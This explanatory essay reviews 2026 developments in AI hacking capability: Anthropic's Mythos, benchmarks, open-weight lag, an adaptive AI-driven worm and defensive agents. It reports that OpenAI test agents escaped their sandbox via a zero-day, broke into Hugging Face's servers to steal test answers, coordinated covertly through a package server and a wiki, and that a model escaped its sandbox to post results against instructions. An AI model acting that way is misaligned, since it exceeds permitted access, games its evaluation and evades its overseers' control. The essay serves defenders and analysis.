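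Clark discussed Mythos more directly at an event held by the news outlet Semafor in April, where he argued that the world must "get ready" because others would soon have such models. The first evidence of this came within the month, when Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step attack in two of ten runs (AISI's later post gives three) and had beaten Mythos on a range of CTF tasks.

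The gap was wider than those scores suggested. The research group Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and placed Mythos about seven months ahead of the existing trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The estimate for Mythos is rough, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early comparisons used a weaker, preliminary version of Mythos, and that others relied on tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

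On a set of 70 smaller hacking tasks, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. This suggests that Clark was right to think of the lag in months, and that defenders with early access to a model had perhaps half a year before attackers could run a similar one without monitoring. The closed models in the comparison predate Mythos, so the results don't show that an open-weight equivalent of Mythos was available.

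### How much was really new

When Anthropic announced Mythos, outsiders could check very little. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos had found, and Anthropic couldn't responsibly publish the rest. Instead, it released cryptographic fingerprints of some unpublished reports. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can use its fingerprint to confirm that the report existed in April. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the fingerprint whether the flaw is real.

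The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws depended partly on extrapolation. Human experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. But Anthropic sent them the flaws that looked most severe, so they might agree less often with the ratings of the rest.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make the model sound formidable. Partners who used up their free credits would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to Mythos and $125 per million it generated. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* noted that a later expansion of the project coincided with news of a draft filing for a stock market listing and a $65 billion funding round. It called Glasswing the company's "most concrete enterprise moat", meaning an advantage with business customers that rivals would struggle to copy. But holding back the model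 cost Anthropic sales outside the program, at least for a while. Anthropic's motives, whatever they were, can't explain AISI's results, because AISI ran its own tests and doesn't sell Claude.

Epoch AI found public evidence that the discoveries were real. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

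The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were particularly unimpressed by Mythos. They had already checked their code with several AI scanners, and Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Curl is a hard test, though, because it is among the most heavily audited programs in the world and may have had few flaws left to find.

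One of Anthropic's own experiments partly addresses the point about spending. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos and Opus 4.6 once each on roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, though the two models' runs may not have cost the same. Mythos caused at least twice as many minor crashes and gained complete control of ten fully patched programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. Epoch AI seems right that Mythos was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was less clear and may lie mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

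### Finding flaws faster than people can patch them

Fewer false alarms save maintainers time, but someone still has to write, test and release each patch. The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had already found more real flaws than they fixed, and in 2026 the gap between flaws found and flaws fixed became very large.

Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws a month in widely used software, and maintainers can patch 200 a month. After six months, 4,800 known flaws remain unpatched. Finding them hasn't made anyone less safe, because they already existed. The danger comes when attackers get a similar model. If it finds only a tenth of the unpatched flaws, attackers have 480 to choose from. Unlike maintainers, they don't have to validate every report or avoid breaking a customer's system.

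Anthropic slows the process further by having professionals check serious findings before reporting them, so that maintainers aren't overwhelmed with reports. Carlini and colleagues said they might eventually have to relax this rule. Doing so would get warnings out sooner but leave volunteers to sort the real flaws from the mistakes.

Mythos could also turn publicly known but not yet widely patched flaws into working exploits, so users have less time to install each update after a patch reveals the flaw. They also have more updates to install. The law firm Clyde & Co reported in *AI-powered cyber threats* (June 10, 2026) that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, for general use with extra safeguards. Glasswing's first partners had a head start of about two months.

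Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run, as they did with fuzzing. Fuzzing also worried people at first because attackers could use it. Old software contains a limited number of flaws, and developers can use the same models to check new code before they release it. For defenders to come out ahead, maintainers have to remove flaws faster than new code adds them, and users have to install the patches. Until then, attackers can benefit from better tools for finding flaws even if defenders have them too.

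## Since July 2026: an accidental intrusion, a self-spreading worm and agents for defense

Mythos had attacked simulated networks and test copies of real software. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, although nobody had asked them to. Clark covered the intrusion in *Import AI 466*, whose title refers to "OpenAI's accidental AI hacker".

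### A hacking test that got out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a reported vulnerability into a working exploit. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the test has 898 problems built from real software flaws. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, says its designers include researchers at UC Berkeley and the Max Planck Institute.

The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the hacking. To find the limit of the models' abilities, OpenAI (2026) made them less likely to refuse dangerous requests and switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no direct internet access, and could install software only through an internal server that fetched it for them.

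The models found a zero-day in that server, reached the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test. OpenAI's later technical report describes how the models combined passwords and access keys that Hugging Face users had exposed online with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between July 11 and 13, they ran commands on 41 of the production servers that process datasets, took full control of at least one production machine, and copied four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also got solutions to the test.

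Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own AI. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort real warnings from routine noise, and a combination of warnings revealed the intruding agents. The company shut them out on July 13. It used AI agents to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. When the company disclosed the intrusion on July 16, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still didn't know whose agents were responsible.

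OpenAI had missed several warnings. In May, agents in its research environment began leaving each other notes on the package server, and an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents overloaded the package server, causing an outage. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed hacking tests on July 7. Agents regained internet access the next day.

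In its first statement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering its models' activity internally. The team's alert came on July 19, six days after the victim, Hugging Face, had ended the intrusion. OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion a day later.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The agents had attacked over a weekend, so it also arranged for serious alerts to reach a person within minutes any day of the week. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed the package server from that research environment and, on July 25, stopped all training and use of the research model. It says the monitoring it applies to its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behavior. Later, as Clark reported in *Import AI 478*, OpenAI had its own models attack its training environment and found more weaknesses to fix.

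### What Clark made of the intrusion

Clark called the incident a "total LessWrong victory", referring to the web forum where people had worried for years about AI systems that pursue a goal by means nobody intended. He stressed that "no experiment has been run" and that the system had acted "of its own volition", unlike in staged demonstrations where laboratories try to provoke such behavior.

That needs qualifying, because OpenAI had asked for attacks as part of an experiment and had removed the usual safeguards. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that thousands of hostile actions "do not make a rogue AI", and separates what the models did from what OpenAI's systems allowed. But nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face, and copying the answers defeated the purpose of the test.

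The same issue describes a second incident, which makes the hacking test less likely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI had given an internal model an ordinary research task and told it to post the results only on the company's Slack, but the task's own instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI paused use of the model and added a monitor that follows long tasks as they run.

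By *Import AI 471*, after outside researchers had investigated the intrusion, Clark was more alarmed. He was now worried by how the agents had cooperated. Hundreds had organized themselves through the package server, and some had helped others at the expense of their own tasks. He wrote that his worry about "humans losing in a conflict against machines" had gone up a lot.

OpenAI's technical report confirms that the agents cooperated. They worked out a system for addressing messages, sharing tools and settling conflicts, and OpenAI later disabled 311 repositories they had used for communication. This evidence is not enough to support Clark's further claim that AI systems may be better than people at coordinating. Many of the agents were copies of one model, working on similar problems with a shared login, which makes cooperation much easier than it is for people in rival companies or countries,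 who have different interests.

Clark also repeated an accusation by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that OpenAI kept training the research model after months in which agents could learn to use the message board. Clark had no inside knowledge and helps run a competitor, but he was right to ask OpenAI for an answer. The technical report partly supports Mowshowitz's claim, since the model had trained while the board and the unauthorized internet access were available.

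*Import AI 472* covered another such case, after the discovery of some 18,000 posts that agents had left on an obscure German wiki in mid-June. The agents were supposed to read the web but not write to it, and they used the wiki to swap answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged the incident. Clark suggested that escapes might be "the new normal", which is plausible, though both cases came from one company.

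### A worm that needs no AI company

In August, Clark covered in *Import AI 467* a program designed so that nobody could shut it down from one place, whereas OpenAI could shut down its agents once it knew about them.

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. The WannaCry worm of 2017 locked hundreds of thousands of computers within days, using a flaw for which a patch had existed for months. Such worms carry a fixed set of exploits, so patching the flaws they exploit stops them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that works out a new attack for each machine. The team came from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow.

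The worm examines a target, looks for a weakness and tries to exploit it. If that fails, it can revise its plan. If it gains full control, it installs a copy of itself, which starts looking for further targets. The worm does all this with its own language model, an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU). When it captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it sets up another copy of the model there. Captured machines that are too weak to run a model, such as internet-connected household devices, send their requests to one that can.

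An AI company can't stop the worm by refusing requests, limiting usage or closing an account, because the worm has no account and runs on its victims' hardware. The model's maker can't recall the weights either. Each new infection costs the attacker nothing. The models are spread over several captured machines, so disconnecting one doesn't stop the rest.

The worm's dependence on powerful GPUs gives defenders something else to watch. Most office computers couldn't run its model, so the worm has to take over a machine with such a GPU and stay connected to it. Guarding GPU machines closely, and blocking printers and cameras from contacting them, would make it much harder for the worm to operate.

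### What the success rates mean

Clark reports that the worm detected vulnerabilities about 80% of the time, exploited about 53% of those it detected, and copied itself in 88% of the cases where exploitation worked. Multiplying the three gives the chance of a complete attack:

0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.37

A 37% success rate sounds like a weak attacker. But a worm can try again, and each copy can try a different approach. If attempts were independent, three of them would succeed at least once with probability

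1 − 0.63³ ≈ 0.75

The worm can also keep spreading without capturing every target, as long as each copy produces more than one new copy on average. At a 37% capture rate, three new targets per copy are enough, since 3 × 0.37 = 1.11.

The results for whole networks are a better guide than either calculation. Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. That is well above 37%, but two independent attempts per machine would have produced about 60%, and the worm had time for more. Some machines probably resisted every copy in much the same way, or were out of reach. The comparison is rough because the 88% matches the whole week's totals (20.4 out of 23.1), so the 37% may not be a true rate for single attempts.

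The researchers planted common vulnerabilities on every machine, so the 62% can't be applied to a well-kept company network. They also deliberately gave the worm no way to hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the study as better evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can work unseen. The same paper notes that familiar measures still stop the worm from spreading: patching, canceling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and dividing a network into separate parts. At around 20 machines a week, the worm would also leave defenders far more time to respond than WannaCry did.

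The model also relied on tools the researchers supplied for exploring the network, gaining control and making copies, and on a structure that split the reasoning into small steps. Those tools account for much of the high replication rate. Guan and colleagues argue that this kind of support lets a small model do work that earlier researchers had thought beyond it. They withheld the details, so a criminal would have to build an equivalent. That takes skill, but it is mostly programming, which AI has made much easier.

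The most worrying result for defenders is that the worm read published warnings and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public after its model's training had ended. In 2024, a description had already been enough for GPT-4 to exploit some flaws. A worm with this ability could exploit new flaws within days of their publication, while many organizations take weeks or months to patch.

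### White blood cells for the internet

Clark concluded that the internet would become "a complex ecology full of attacker and defender AI agents". Some agents might run on stolen computers, beyond human control. People might then have to release their own agents to act as "white blood cells" against these.

Within one organization, this idea is reasonable and already partly in use. Hugging Face's AI helped detect an intruder and reconstruct what it had done. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm into a tool that finds and patches weaknesses before an attacker arrives. Defensive agents could also cut off an infected machine when nobody is at work. The network's owner can authorize all this, decide which actions need a person's approval and keep a record of what the agents do.

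But white blood cells protect the body they belong to, and the internet has no single owner. The people whose machines most need help don't patch them and probably won't install a defensive agent either. In many countries, using an agent to enter those machines without permission is a crime, even if the agent only repairs them. Governments can make exceptions, as when a US court allowed the FBI in 2021 to remove hackers' backdoors from hundreds of email servers without asking the owners. But that operation dealt with one known problem in one country. An agent working across the internet would have to make its own decisions in many countries, and no authority could approve them all.

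Well-meant repairs can also do damage. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm and installed Microsoft's patch, and its traffic clogged the networks it was meant to protect. A modern agent might restart a hospital computer during an operation, or mistake another defender's agent for an attacker. Criminals who hijacked a defensive agent would gain whatever access it had. And a good purpose doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within its limits, since the July intrusion began with agents doing an authorized job.

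Clark says only that people "may" need such agents. The case for them is strong on networks whose owners have agreed to them, but weak elsewhere.

### How far behind open models are

In 2024 Clark asked what would happen once anyone could download a model that hacked as well as GPT-4, and the worm is one example of what can happen. Defenders now need to know how long they have between the release of a powerful closed model and the release of an open-weight equivalent.

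*Import AI 465* reported AISI's estimate that leading open models trailed by four to seven months in cyber, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The models were further behind on long simulated attacks than on narrow tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two estimates use different methods, so the higher figure doesn't mean the gap has grown again.

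The average may not hold for particular models. An open equivalent of Mythos could well take longer than six or seven months, because Mythos was unusually far ahead of its time. Six or seven months from its announcement in April would be October or November 2026.

Open models have refusals too, but these are easy to remove. *Import AI 473* covered a survey by the startup 10a Labs, which counted 3,471 repositories of "uncensored" models on Hugging Face. Cybersecurity tools were among the three most common types. Clark noted in *Import AI 476* that the French developer Mistral was promoting its Large 4 model partly for its lack of refusals.

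Defenders have good reasons to want such a model. When Hugging Face first tried to analyze the July intrusion, it used commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to running the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an attack. The company has a commercial interest in open models, but the problem was real. A more permissive model would have helped its investigation, though it would help criminals in the same way.

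One proposed safeguard is for developers to test how harmful an open model could become before they release it. According to *Import AI 468*, the startup Thinking Machines trained versions of its Inkling model to comply with harmful requests and found them about as capable at cyber tasks as open models already available. This check is sensible for a single release, but if every developer compares its model with those already available, a long series of small improvements can each pass while the overall danger keeps rising.

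### From software to cryptography

In an October 2026 speech at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, printed in *Import AI 477*, Clark said that progress in coding had made AI much better at both attacking and defending computers. He called the good and bad effects inseparable. A few weeks earlier, *Import AI 470* had covered evidence from METR that reports of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply in 2026. The evidence covers reported flaws, not attacks or repairs. The increase included reports about curl, whose maintainers had been unimpressed by Mythos.

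On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The announcement is too recent for Import AI to have covered it.

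A weakness in a cryptographic method affects every program that uses the method, however well written, so patching one program can't remove the weakness. The remedy is to replace the method everywhere, including in old devices that nobody maintains. The newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers are unaffected by these weaknesses and can serve as replacements. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027.

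If open models also trail by six to seven months in this field, others could make the same discovery in June or July 2027, counting from December 5. This is only a rough guess, because Epoch AI measured hacking skill rather than mathematical research. It also compared open models with closed ones already on the market, while these discoveries came from models that neither company had released. On the other hand, researchers elsewhere now know there is something to find, which could speed them up.
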